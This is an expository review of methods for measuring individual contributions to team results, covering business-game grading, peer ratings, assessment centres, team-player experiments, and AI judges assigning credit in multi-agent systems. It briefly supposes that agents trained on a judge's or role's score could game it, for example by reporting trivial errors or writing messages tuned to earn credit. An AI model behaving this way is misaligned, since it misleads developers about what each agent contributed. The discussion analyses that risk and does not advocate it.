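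Role scores can also penalise students for helping the company. A production director who pays for overtime to fill a valuable order raises the cost per unit and loses points. Bernard's follow-up suggests that such choices were common. Only 11% of the students said yes when asked directly whether the scoring had caused conflicts, but 69% described a conflict between their job's figures and the company's interest when asked about their own decisions. Most of them (61% of all students) had put the company first, and 5% had put their own job first.

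Bernard thinks the students may have favoured the company because the individual score was worth only 20% of the grade in that course, and suggests giving the score more weight. A higher weight would probably lead to more selfish decisions, which Bernard would welcome as realistic, but it would not make the score a better measure of contribution.

Role scores for AI agents have similar weaknesses. If a developer scores a reviewing agent by the number of errors it finds, the score depends on how many errors the programming agent made, and a reviewer paired with a careful programmer will seem to have done little. Training the reviewer on this score could also encourage it to report trivial errors. Students had reasons not to inflate their role scores, because they also cared about the rest of their grade and their classmates' opinion of them, but an agent rewarded only for its role score has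 no comparable restraint.

Unlike a teacher, a developer can give every candidate for a role the same work. If two reviewing agents check the same 50 programs, the programming agent's carelessness affects both equally, so the numbers of genuine errors they find can be compared fairly. This measures how well an agent does its job, which can differ from what it adds to the team. For example, a reviewer might find every error but write reports that the programming agent ignores.

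Teach also proposed judging decisions without waiting for their results. The designer of a game knows the equation that turns price, advertising and quality into demand, so the program can calculate how much demand would have changed if the company had spent a little more on any of them. A company has divided its money well if the last dollar spent on each brings in about the same return. A teacher could use this to judge how a marketing director spent a small budget without blaming the director for its size. But the method needs a known equation, and most of the work that people give to AI agents doesn't have one.

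### Giving each player a separate part of the company

Another approach is to change the game so that players depend on each other less. Messmer (1976), in *A Simulation Enhancement to Observe, Motivate and Evaluate Individual Performance*, describes an addition to a marketing game called COMPETE, which divides the United States into three regions and produces an income statement for each. Each team elects a president, and the other three members each manage a region, deciding its prices, advertising, sales staff and production orders.

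The program calculates four indices for each player, covering earnings, market share, how closely inventory matches demand, and salary, with 1.00 as the average. The first three go into a weighted average, and each company chooses the weights to suit its strategy. For example, if a company gives earnings a weight of 0.5, market share 0.3 and inventory 0.2, a player with indices of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 scores 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 1.08. The grade averages this score with the player's salary index and a measure of improvement since the last round, which is included so that players who start badly have a reason to keep trying. The president's score depends on the whole company's performance.

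The salary index is the most unusual part. Managers negotiate their pay with the president, who can dismiss them, and they can leave for a company that offers more. A manager whom other companies want should therefore earn more, so salary is a rough market estimate of each player's value. Friends could agree to overpay each other, but this would reduce their company's profits, because the program deducts salaries from them. Players without a job receive benefits equal to 80% of the lowest salary in the game, for at most two rounds.

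Messmer reports no results, so we can't tell how well the salaries reflected ability. The regional figures reflect one person's work more closely than company-wide market share does, but they still depend on how much advertising money the president gives each region. A manager with twice the budget should sell more. Three people who each run a region also work less as a team than a marketing director and a production director who need each other every round, so the game is easier to grade partly because it involves less teamwork.

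Developers can divide an AI team's work in the same way by giving each agent one part of a program with its own tests. This works well when the parts are independent. But the program may fail even if every part passes its tests, because the parts don't fit together, and their scores won't show which agent was at fault.

### Playing the game again alone

In two studies, Anderson and Lawton tried to exclude teammates' influence by having final-year students manage a company alone in the game Micromatic, after playing twelve quarters of it in teams. The game calculated solo and team results in the same way.

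Anderson and Lawton call the computer-controlled rivals in the 1995 study "semi-intelligent". The rivals reacted rationally to the student's decisions, but a student with a good strategy could beat them. The study compared students' solo results with seven measures, including the team's result, and found a significant relationship only with the student's average grade in business courses.

The researchers then compared only the best and worst quarters of the solo players, reasoning that a crude measure might still separate the extremes. This left 19 students, and the link between solo and team results came close to statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.06. If there were no real link, a result at least this strong would turn up about 6% of the time.

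In the 1997 study, students competed against each other instead of against computer rivals. Each of the 44 students ran a company in one of three simulated industries, which had identical conditions and 14 or 15 companies each. They again played twelve quarters, and the solo game counted for 15% of the course grade. Anderson and Lawton again found no significant relationship between solo and team results. When they looked at only the last four quarters, by which time the students should have mastered the game, the relationship was slightly negative.

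Students tended to do better when playing alone if they scored well on a quiz about reading the company's reports, forecast their sales accurately or had good grades. Solo results were most strongly related to the time students said they had spent on their decisions, and were not significantly related to scores on tests of intelligence and critical thinking. Team results were not significantly related to any of the measures. Anderson and Lawton concluded that teachers should give team results as little weight in grades as possible until somebody can show what those results measure.

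### Why solo and team results might not match

A team's result mixes one student's ability with everyone else's, so these studies would have found much the same results even if working alone and working in a team required exactly the same ability. They therefore don't show that the two require different abilities.

Suppose a team's result is exactly the average of its $n$ members' abilities, that there is no luck, and that the solo game measures ability perfectly. Suppose also that abilities vary equally, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the abilities of teammates are unrelated. The correlation between one member's ability $a_i$ and the team's average $\bar a$ is then

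$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a_i,\bar a)}{\sigma(a_i)\,\sigma(\bar a)} = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma \cdot \sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For a team of four, the expected correlation between a student's solo result and the team's result is only 0.5, even under ideal conditions. In practice it would be lower. If solo results correlate at 0.7 with ability, and team results correlate at 0.7 with the members' average ability, the expected correlation falls to about 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or roughly 0.25. With 44 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.25 more than half the time.

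Small samples could explain most of what Anderson and Lawton found, including the near-significant result from 1995. They explain the slightly negative relationship in the last four quarters of the 1997 study less well, because if the true correlation were 0.25, a sample of 44 would give a negative one only about one time in twenty. But results from four quarters are noisier than results from twelve, so the true correlation for those quarters was probably below 0.25.

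Weak measures are also part of the explanation. In the 1995 study, students' ratings of their own management skills had almost no correlation with their teammates' ratings of them. Both questionnaires were supposed to measure the same thing, so at least one must have been a bad measure. The solo game seems better, since its results in 1997 were related to quiz scores and accurate forecasts. But the results were also strongly related to time spent, which suggests that the game measured effort as well as ability. It also came after the team game, so a capable student who was busy with other courses by then could easily have done badly.

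There is some direct evidence that solo and team play differ. Gosenpud and Washbush (1991), in *Predicting Simulation Performance*, had 124 students play in teams for five weeks. They then broke up the teams in two of the four classes, chosen at random, and those students finished the game alone. Grades in accounting and finance courses predicted the results of students who played alone but not of those who stayed in teams. A student's main subject also mattered only in solo play. Teams did better when students had chosen their teammates because they expected to do well or get along with them.

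This evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation between accounting grades and results was 0.27 for solo players and 0.10 for team players, with roughly 60 students in each group. Only the solo correlation is statistically significant, but a difference this large between the two would arise by chance about a third of the time. Lower correlations in teams would also follow from the averaging argument. In addition, the solo players did not work entirely alone. Those who kept collaborating after the teams broke up, mostly with former teammates, did better.

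The solo studies show that a team's result poorly predicts how well one member would do alone. Each student played in only one team, so the studies cannot show whether good solo players add more to their teams.

### Solo tests for AI agents

Developers usually choose a model for an AI team by its benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of tasks that each model typically does alone. A benchmark is a solo replay on a much larger scale. A developer can run an agent alone thousands of times, which mostly removes the problems of small samples and tired students.

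The remaining possibility is that the agent behaves differently in a team. In the earlier software-team example, the planner scored 0 alone but raised the coders' score from 40 to 80. A benchmark that required working programs would have ranked it last. Solo tests do not normally measure whether an agent writes instructions that others can follow or corrects a teammate's mistakes before building on their work.

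Solo scores also don't help when several agents run on the same model and differ only in their place in the team, because the agents have the same expected score alone, however much their contributions to the team differ. A solo test is more useful for deciding whether to use a team at all, because if one agent does as well alone as five do together, there is no need to measure each agent's contribution.

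### Counting teams, not students

Studies of business games often contain a statistical mistake that makes their evidence look stronger than it is. If four teammates share a result, a researcher may enter it into the data once for each student, counting one result as four.

Glomnes (2005), in *The Effect on Game Performance of Different Measures and Units of Analysis*, shows how much this can matter. The data came from 34 teams of two to five students in Norway. A total of 105 students had answered a questionnaire about themselves and their work on the game. Glomnes analysed the data twice, first with each student as a separate case and then with each team as one case, using the average of its members' answers. Here are the results for the effect of gender on the final value of the company, where a positive number means that men did better:

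| | 105 students | 34 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect (standardised) | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| t-value (effect divided by its standard error) | 3.52 | 2.02 |
| Significant? | Yes, at the 1% level | No |

The estimate hardly changed, but its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, nearly doubled from about 0.09 to 0.17. Glomnes attributes the loss of significance to the smaller number of cases and does not discuss the fact that the 105 students were not independent cases, because teammates had the same result by definition.

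The damage depends on how alike teammates are in whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose every team has $m$ members with the same result, and $\rho$ is the correlation between teammates in, say, hours of work. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If teammates are no more alike than strangers, $\rho$ is 0 and the standard error needs no correction. If they are identical, $\rho$ is 1, and for teams of three the standard error should be $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times as large. For gender, $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 in Glomnes's data, where 12 of the 34 teams were all male or all female. For the number of analyses a team carried out, $\rho$ is close to 1, since that number describes the whole team.

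Correcting the mistake does not always overturn a finding. When Glomnes measured success by the company's rank instead of its value, both gender and the number of analyses were significant even with 34 teams. However, men from losing teams and women from winning teams were less likely to return the questionnaire, which would make men look more successful than they were.

The same problem affects some of the other studies. Washbush and Gosenpud found that the lower-ranked companies had learned more, with a p-value of 0.043, but they treated 43 students as separate cases. Most of their teams had three members, so there were probably about 15 companies. If teammates learned similar amounts, which seems likely, the true p-value is higher and the finding may not be significant. Anderson and Lawton's 44 solo players also came from a much smaller number of teams. Their main result was that they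 found no link. The mistake did not create that result, but the smaller number of teams means the study had even less chance of finding a link.

The mistake would be just as easy to make with AI agents. If five agents work together on 20 runs, a log with one row per agent has 100 rows but only 20 team results. If those runs are ten attempts at each of two tasks, they are good evidence about how the team does on those two tasks, but they provide a sample of only two for predicting how it will do on new tasks.

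## Ratings by teammates, assessors and AI judges

Teammates see things that no company report records, such as who came to the meetings and whose forecast the team used. Many teachers therefore ask students to rate each other, and use the ratings to turn one team grade into several. A common formula is

$$\text{individual grade} = \text{team grade} \times \frac{\text{member's mean rating}}{\text{team's mean rating}}.$$

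Suppose a team of three earns 80, and its members receive mean ratings of 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5 out of 5. The team's mean rating is 4.0, so their individual grades are 80 × 4.5/4.0 = 90, 80 × 4.0/4.0 = 80 and 80 × 3.5/4.0 = 70.

The individual grades always average to the team grade, so the formula can rank members within a team but cannot compare members of different teams. Three excellent students who give each other 5 and three idle students who give each other 2 all get their team's grade. A student who gains 10% in a weak team may well have done less than one who loses 10% in a strong team.

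Generous raters also shrink the adjustments. If every rating in the example were half a point higher, the gaps between members' ratings would be the same, but the grades would be about 89, 80 and 71.

Scherpereel (2010), in *Peer to Peer*, describes a form that asks students to divide an imaginary $100 of pay among the team and to put at least one member in the highest category and at least one in the lowest. The category rule prevents students from rating everyone the same, but it forces them to put someone in the lowest category even if everyone contributed equally. Anderson and Lawton (1988), in *A Form and Process for Nonconfidential Peer Evaluations*, have each team fill in a form together early in the game, purely for discussion, and collect confidential ratings at the end.

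### How well teammates' ratings work

In *Assessing contributions to group assignments*, Johnston and Miles (2004) used the ratio formula with 61 psychology students, who did research in 15 groups but wrote separate reports. Each student rated every group member, including themselves, on seven tasks such as collecting data. The scale ran from 3 for a major contribution to −1 for a hindrance. One student lost 22 percentage points and another gained 20, but most marks hardly changed.

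Because students wrote separate reports, their ratings could be checked against individual marks rather than a shared grade. Teammates' ratings of a student correlated at 0.38 with the mark that the student's report had earned before any adjustment. Students' ratings of themselves had no significant correlation with that mark, and were higher than their teammates' ratings of them (18.5 out of 21 on average, against 17.1). The correlation for teammates' ratings is encouraging but modest, and the best writer in a group may not have contributed most to the research.

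Self-ratings don't always improve with feedback. *Back to the Future* (Scherpereel and Bowers, 2008) studied 104 business students who rated themselves and their teammates three times in a term and saw the results of the first two rounds. The share who rated their own communication higher than their teammates rated it rose from 52% to 66% among men and from 33% to 48% among women. The women's final share is about what one would expect if they were as likely to overrate themselves as to underrate themselves.

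Many universities use a rating system called CATME. Ohland, Loughry and colleagues (2012), in *The Comprehensive Assessment of Team Member Effectiveness*, developed a short version in which students rate each other from 1 to 5 in five areas, with descriptions of the behaviour that deserves a 1, 3 or 5. A 3 is supposed to mean satisfactory work, but the average rating was about 4.2. The system also calculates the ratio in the formula above, with and without the student's self-rating.

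Ohland and colleagues found that among 98 first-year students, a student's average rating correlated at 0.51 with their final course grade. Team projects counted for 40% of that grade, so it was not a purely individual measure. In another group of 358 students, the ratings explained 58% of the variation in how much teammates wanted to work with someone again, and 26% of the variation in how much they liked that person. This suggests that the ratings measure more than popularity. But the same teammates answered both sets of questions, so a general good or bad impression of someone could have affected all their answers.

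Students' ratings can also disagree with outsiders' ratings. McEnery and Blanchard (1999), in *Validity of multiple ratings of business student performance in a management simulation*, had 261 business students play the simulation Looking Glass while graduate students and faculty assessed their management skills. The students' ratings of themselves agreed with their teammates' ratings, but neither agreed with the assessors'. McEnery and Blanchard recommend self-ratings and peer ratings for helping students develop, provided that raters are anonymous and no rewards depend on the result, a condition that using the ratings for grades would violate.

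Raters agree more when they have facts about performance. *Teams and performance appraisal* (Valle and Davis, 1999) studied 44 people in seven teams who had information about each other's scores on individual tests and contributions to team exercises. Their ratings agreed closely and were strongly related to performance. However, people who have seen the same test scores can agree just by repeating them, in which case the ratings are reliable but may add little information beyond the scores.

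In the largest of these studies, *Beyond the Grade*, Randazzo-Davis, Nelson and Nelson (2025) analysed ratings from 2,012 students in 445 international teams of the X-Culture project. Teammates' ratings of communication, work ethic and technical competence predicted how well instructors thought the team had done, while ratings of leadership and effort predicted it less well. Students also rated more generously than instructors. The study shows that members of good teams rate each other highly, perhaps partly because they know that the team is doing well. It cannot show whether the ratings rank the members of a team correctly, because they all share the result that the ratings predict.

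### Separating the rater from the person rated

Leaving out self-ratings removes one bias but creates another, which favors harsh raters. Suppose A, B and C have contributed equally. A and B give both of their teammates a 4, while C gives both a 3. C receives two 4s, for a mean of 4.0. A and B each receive a 4 and a 3, for a mean of 3.5. With a team grade of 80, C gets 87 and the others get 76. C finishes 11 points ahead because C's harsh ratings lower the others' means but not C's own.

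The social relations model, a method from psychology, can correct for this. It treats the rating $X_{ij}$ that person $i$ gives person $j$ as a sum:

$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + g_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $a_i$ is rater $i$'s tendency to give high or low ratings, and $b_j$ is how highly people in general rate $j$. The term $g_{ij}$ is the effect of anything specific to $i$'s view of $j$, such as a friendship or a quarrel, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. In the example, C rated B one point lower than A did, and rated A one point lower than B did. The model attributes these differences to C's tendency, $a_C$, and gives all three members the same $b$.

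If C had marked down only A, the difference would instead be partly due to their relationship. Separating a relationship from random error takes more than one rating per pair, for example from several questions or weeks. The model also doesn't make different teams comparable. Adding 1 to every $a$ in a team and subtracting 1 from every $b$ leaves the ratings unchanged, so a team of generous raters can produce the same ratings as a team of excellent members.

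Ohland and colleagues split the variation in CATME ratings in a similar way, using 17 student teams:

| Area | Person rated | Rater | Particular pair, and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to the team's work | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Interacting with teammates | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| Keeping the team on track | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Expecting quality | 9% | 60% | 31% |
| Having relevant knowledge and skills | 11% | 53% | 37% |

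In three of the five areas, the rater mattered roughly four to seven times as much as the person rated. The person rated mattered most only for "contributing to the team's work". Some of the differences between raters may be real, because students can behave differently towards different teammates. Ohland and colleagues could not separate this from differences in how generous the raters were.

Averaging over several raters makes the ratings more reliable. If we ignore the raters' general habits, the reliability of a mean of $k$ ratings is $a/(a+b/k)$, where $a$ is the first column and $b$ is the last. With four raters, the most that any student in these teams had, this gives $37/(37+32/4) = 0.82$ for contributing to the team's work but only $9/(9+31/4) = 0.54$ for expecting quality. The published figures are 0.90 and 0.70, which these variances would produce only with about eight raters.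 A teacher who wants to adjust grades would therefore do better to use the question about contribution than the average of all five.

### What assessment centres measure

Employers usually care about a candidate's ability, not about what the candidate added to one team. Many run assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates in several exercises, such as a group discussion or a business game. The assessors score each candidate on dimensions such as leadership and planning.

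These scores may not measure stable traits. If they did, someone who showed strong leadership in the discussion should also tend to show it in the business game. Petrides, Weinstein and colleagues, in *An investigation into assessment centre validity, fairness, and selection drivers*, studied 487 people at a British distribution company, whom assessors scored on nine dimensions in six exercises. The scores clustered by exercise, so someone's leadership score in one exercise resembled their other scores in that exercise more than their leadership scores in other exercises. Fleenor, in *Constructs and developmental assessment centers*, found the same pattern among 102 public-sector managers, whose scores also did not relate to job performance as expected.

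One explanation is that assessors form a single impression of a candidate in each exercise and let it affect every score they give for that exercise. Another is that people really perform differently in different exercises, so that someone who chairs a meeting well may handle a budget badly. In that case the assessors are right, and it is a mistake to expect a trait to show up in every exercise.

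Later work suggests that the case against traits was overstated. *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues, 2011) analysed four independent sets of scores with a model that groups narrow dimensions into broad ones. Broad dimensions, exercises and general performance all helped to explain the scores. But the effects of dimensions and exercises varied widely in size between centres, so an employer cannot assume that a particular centre measures traits well.

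A teacher who scores students on leadership, planning and analysis in a single business game may therefore get much the same number three times. Averaging scores over more exercises would measure general ability better. Suppose a quarter of the variance in scores comes from students' general ability and the rest is specific to each exercise. A score from one exercise then correlates at $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ with general ability, and the average over six exercises correlates at $\sqrt{0.25/(0.25+0.75/6)}$, or about 0.82.

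Trained assessors are not necessarily better judges than peers, either. *A Comparison of Self-, Peer, and Assessor Evaluations of Managerial Potential* examines how 186 employees of a petroleum company and their assessors reached overall judgements. Assessors and peers differed most in how much weight they gave each dimension, which may help explain the disagreement in McEnery and Blanchard's study. In *Construct Validity of Self- and Peer Evaluations of Performance Dimensions* (1992), peers' ratings at an assessment centre predicted who would advance in their job, while self-ratings did not.

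### AI agents that rate one another

AI agents can rate each other in the same way, without friendships influencing their ratings. A developer can also hide the agents' names, change the order of their answers and ask for the ratings again. Every agent can rate the members of every team, whereas students know only their own teammates. With the same raters for all teams, a developer can compare members of different teams, which the ratio formula does not allow.

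*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of peer rating among AI models. Twelve models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote 35 questions each, answered all 420 and rated every answer from 1 to 10. They also rated answers to two existing sets of questions with known solutions, one on common misconceptions and one on mathematics. A model's average rating from its peers correlated with its accuracy at 0.90 on the misconceptions set and 0.87 on the mathematics set. The models' ratings of themselves correlated with accuracy at only 0.54 on the misconceptions set.

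Like human raters, most of the AI models rated their own answers higher than their peers did, and some were much harsher than others. Correcting for harshness, much as the social relations model does, moved no AI model more than two places in the ranking.

These results are impressive, but the models worked separately, so the ratings measured each model's ability rather than its contribution to a shared result. The correlations are also high because the ratings were averaged over hundreds of answers. When one of the researchers rated 540 individual answers to the models' own questions, the correlation with the peer ratings was 0.52. Rating individual answers is closer to what a developer has to do to find out what each agent added to one run.

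*DRF* (2025) applies peer rating within a team. Each agent proposes a solution, the others score it in the next round, and a program works backwards through the scores to calculate each agent's contribution. This credits proposals that teammates like, so an agent whose rough idea led a teammate to a better one could receive too little credit.

Agents also seem less inclined than people to take credit and avoid blame. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 400 pairs of agents play a game in which bolder choices brought larger rewards but a higher risk of loss. Each pair played the midpoint of its two choices, and both agents got the same result. After each round, the agents divided the credit or blame on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, agents claimed 0.031 more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. For 764 people who had played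 the same game, the gap was 0.081. All the agents ran on one older model, Llama 3.3, so newer models may behave differently.

### Asking an AI judge to divide the credit

A developer can also have a language model outside the team rate each agent's contribution. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) proposes this for teams whose members talk to each other, where exact Shapley values would take too many runs. The model receives the question, the agents' conversation, their individual outputs and the final answer, and estimates how much each agent contributed. *MARS-RA* (2026) instead has a model compare agents and turns the comparisons into scores. If the model judged agents by their true Shapley values, the scores would approach those values, but according to the paper, this should not be expected in practice.

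Jiang and colleagues checked an AI judge against exact Shapley values. They used 50 medical questions and a team of three agents that worked on separate parts of each answer, which made it affordable to score every possible smaller team. The judge's ranking of the agents had an average rank correlation of 0.479 with the exact ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were no ties, this would mean that the judge put about 74% of pairs of agents in the right order. Here is how it compared with two other methods:

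| Method | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values | Average model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, asked for overall contributions | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| Model traces each point in the answer to its source | 0.814 | 13.7 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 95.9 |

The tracing method also relies on a language model's judgement, but it asks many small questions about who supplied what and leaves the division of credit to a formula. So the weak result for the overall judge probably says more about the question than about the model. This was also a fairly easy test, because the agents did not react to each other and the researchers left out scoring criteria on which their baseline judge gave inconsistent verdicts. A judge would probably do worse on a team whose members argue and revise each other's work. (Asking a judge to find the error in a failed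 run is a different task, since it concerns responsibility.)

Reading the team's conversation can change a judge's verdict. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate the same answers with and without messages that other people had supposedly written about the question. The messages changed the ratings, in opposite directions for different judges. Medical researchers often avoid a similar problem by not telling the person who assesses a patient which treatment the patient received. A developer can likewise withhold the conversation from a judge that scores only the final answer, but a judge that divides the credit among teammates has to read it.

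Judges can also be wrong about quality. Guerra and colleagues gave the judges answers known to be correct. The judges rated these answers 4 or 5 out of 5 in 97.5% of cases when they had the official solution, but in only 73.3% without it. There is normally no official solution that shows what each agent contributed.

### Favouritism, length and tone

Students may favour their friends, and AI judges may favour models from their own family, meaning the same developer's models in the same series. Favouritism in AI judges is hard to measure because their own family's answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing a judge's scores with separate, trusted judgements of the same answers.

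In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI judges favour their own model family, using a method that doesn't require knowing the true quality of every answer. Models from four families judged pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. The researchers then compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference for Yi was also 7.6 points, and all four families showed some favouritism, between 3.4 and 8.4 points. A simpler measure compares how often a judge prefers its own family with how often it prefers the others, but this mixes favouritism with answer quality. It made Qwen, which wrote the best answers, look strongly biased at 16 points, and Yi, which wrote the worst, look unbiased.

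One likely cause is familiarity, because a judge can more easily predict text from its own model family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Hiding the agents' names would therefore not be enough to remove the effect.

Favouritism varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports favouritism towards their own answers in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some weaker Claude models, and no favouritism towards their own family in Llama and Mistral models. But Awuni and colleagues found a small effect in a different version of Llama, using a different method. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the exact figures matter less than the method of checking for favouritism.

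In a team whose agents all run on the same model, a judge's favouritism towards its own model family should not affect the ranking much, because it helps all of them. It matters in a mixed team when the judge is related to only some of the members. Adding judges from other families helps only if the panel is balanced. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a balanced panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

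Older AI judges also often preferred whichever answer came first. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, swapping the order reversed the winner in 55% of pairs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this bias has almost disappeared in judges from 2026, and it found no tendency in those judges to follow a majority opinion. But answer length, emotional tone and appeals to authority still affected all five of the newer judges.

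The evidence on length is mixed:

- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no effect of length in any of 21 judges, on one benchmark with one way of measuring it.
- *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and two other judges preferred longer answers even when the extra text was filler, while a Claude judge preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

The effect seems to depend on the judge and the test, so a developer should check the judge they plan to use. One way is to add filler to one agent's messages and see whether that agent's share of the credit changes. The developer could test a more confident tone or an invented job title in the same way.

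These biases would matter most if a developer trained agents on the judge's scores. The agents write the messages that the judge reads, so training could teach them to write in ways that earn more credit, whether or not this helps the team. Students can also try to impress their teammates, but teammates have usually seen who did the work.

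## Experiments that move members between teams

A researcher can measure a member's contribution by putting that member in several teams and comparing the teams' scores, rather than by asking for opinions. To calculate each member's contribution from the scores, the researcher needs enough different combinations of members, and luck must be unrelated to who joins which team. An experimenter can arrange both. It is harder to control whether a member adds about the same amount to every team, so the experimenter has to find that out.

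### How to find a team player

Weidmann and Deming looked for people whose teams do better than the members' skills would predict. Their method has five steps:

1. Test each person alone. Participants memorised words, images and stories, searched for the highest value of a hidden mathematical function in 15 guesses, and completed visual patterns.
2. Assign each person to several teams at random. Over two visits to a laboratory, people joined up to four groups of three, which did group versions of the same tasks. In the guessing task, for example, each member had five of the 15 guesses.
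3. Predict each group's score on each task from its members' solo scores.
4. Subtract the prediction from the group's actual score, and average the remainders across the three tasks.
5. Average these remainders over all the groups that a person joined. The result is that person's "team player index".

In symbols, the score of group $g$ on task $k$ is

$$G_{gk} = \alpha_k \sum_{i \in g} X_{ik} + \varepsilon_{gk},$$

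where $X_{ik}$ is member $i$'s solo score, $\alpha_k$ is how much solo skill matters for the group's score, and $\varepsilon_{gk}$ is the remainder. The scores are in standard deviations. If someone's four groups beat their predictions by 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, that person's index is 0.2.

In Weidmann and Deming's example, a chess grandmaster would improve any chess team but would not necessarily have a high index, because the prediction already accounts for the grandmaster's skill. One group per person would not be enough to calculate the index, because a group may beat its prediction thanks to one member or because three people happened to get on well. If someone's groups keep beating their predictions while the teammates change, that person is the likely cause.

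Before each session, the researchers sorted the participants by skill into a top, a middle and a bottom third, and drew one member of each group from each third. This made the groups similar in skill, so that other differences between them would be easier to see.

### What the experiment found

The final sample had 255 people in 343 groups. A person one standard deviation above average as a team player raised a group's score by 0.129 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of skill at the task. Weidmann and Deming's 2020 working paper gives 0.127 after a further adjustment for teammates who had already met.

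Without adjustment for skill, the effect was 0.244. This figure is closer to ability as defined here, because it includes everything a person brings to a team. The smaller figure, 0.129, isolates the part that solo tests don't measure. Weidmann and Deming say that skill explains about half of the variance in people's contributions. But 0.129 and 0.244 are standard deviations, which have to be squared to compare variances, and by that calculation skill explains about 72%.

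To check whether the effect could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the participants into imaginary groups 5,000 times and repeated the analysis. An effect as large as the real one appeared in 2.6% of the shuffles. This test suits team data because it keeps the three members of each group tied to a single score.

In a second, less successful check, Weidmann and Deming used the index to predict how 85 groups would do on a code-breaking task that was not used to calculate it. Groups with a higher average index did better, by 0.145 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the index, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.185). Groups with at least one member more than a standard deviation above average did significantly better, but the working paper calls that comparison exploratory and its cut-off somewhat arbitrary. The published article says the task validates the team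 player effect, which is a generous reading of the planned test.

The index is also too noisy to judge one person by. Suppose that everything else in a group's remainder, including the effects of the other two members, has a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging over four groups reduces this to 0.3, which is still more than twice the standard deviation of the real differences between people, 0.129. Those differences would then account for only about 16% of the variance in people's indices. Raising that share to 80% would take about 87 groups per person. Weidmann and Deming acknowledge the noise and concentrate on how much people differ in general. Their experiment is decent evidence that team players exist, but a teacher could not grade students with four short games.

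The experiment also found that a member's contribution can appear in a teammate's results. In the memory task, 92% of groups divided the material so that each person memorised one kind. People remembered more of their own material when their teammates were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Recall improved by 0.092 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the teammates' average score on that test, although the teammates never saw the material. Weidmann and Deming suggest that socially skilled teammates encourage others to try harder. Measuring contributions with a role indicator would have credited the recall entirely to the person who memorised the material.

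### Managers and leaders

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) used the same approach for managers in *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, assigning each at random to several teams. Good managers had roughly twice the impact of good workers. Managers who nominated themselves did worse than those chosen by lottery, partly because they were overconfident, especially about their social skills. Bernard's grading method for business games lets students choose their own jobs, so some of the students who overrate themselves most may become chief executives.

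*How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, reports that participants who did well in the laboratory received more promotions at work. In a separate study of shops, an increase of one standard deviation in the manager's quality raised a shop's annual sales by $4.1 million, or 25%. The promotion result more directly supports moving managers between teams. The shop study used measures of managers' skills, so it mainly shows that those skills matter in a real business.

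Repeatedly assembling human teams is expensive, and using AI agents instead is cheaper. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three AI followers. The AI followers all ran on GPT-4o.

The teams solved puzzles such as finding the fault in a broken machine. Each member had eight clues, half of which nobody else had. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them, put the clues together and give a probability for each of five possible answers. About half the leaders began with human teams and the rest with AI teams, so that practice would not favour either kind.

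Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI agents. The correlation between the two average scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after a correction for noise. The correction divides the observed correlation by a measure of how reliable the two tests are:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{human}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{AI}}}}.$$

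Correcting the correlation from 0.67 to 0.81 implies dividing by a square root of about 0.83. The corrected figure estimates how closely the two abilities are related. An employer who has only a candidate's actual score with AI followers should expect the uncorrected 0.67. After the researchers adjusted for skills such as typing and solving the puzzles alone, the correlation was 0.52, or 0.69 with the correction.

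These leaders were easier to measure than Weidmann and Deming's team members because the leader gathered all the information and gave the answer alone, so the team's score depended far more on one person. Replacing an average leader with one who was a standard deviation better raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.244 for an ordinary member in Weidmann and Deming's experiment. A good leader solved 53% of the puzzles, and one equally far below average solved 10%.

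The test cost $23 per participant with AI followers, against $114 with human followers. It shows that GPT-4o can replace human followers in tests that rank human leaders on this kind of puzzle, but it doesn't measure how much GPT-4o contributed as a follower or how well it would lead. The AI followers were also imperfect substitutes. Leaders who used more positive language did better with human followers, but this link was much weaker with AI followers. Some leaders also said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and suggested ways to approach the puzzle.

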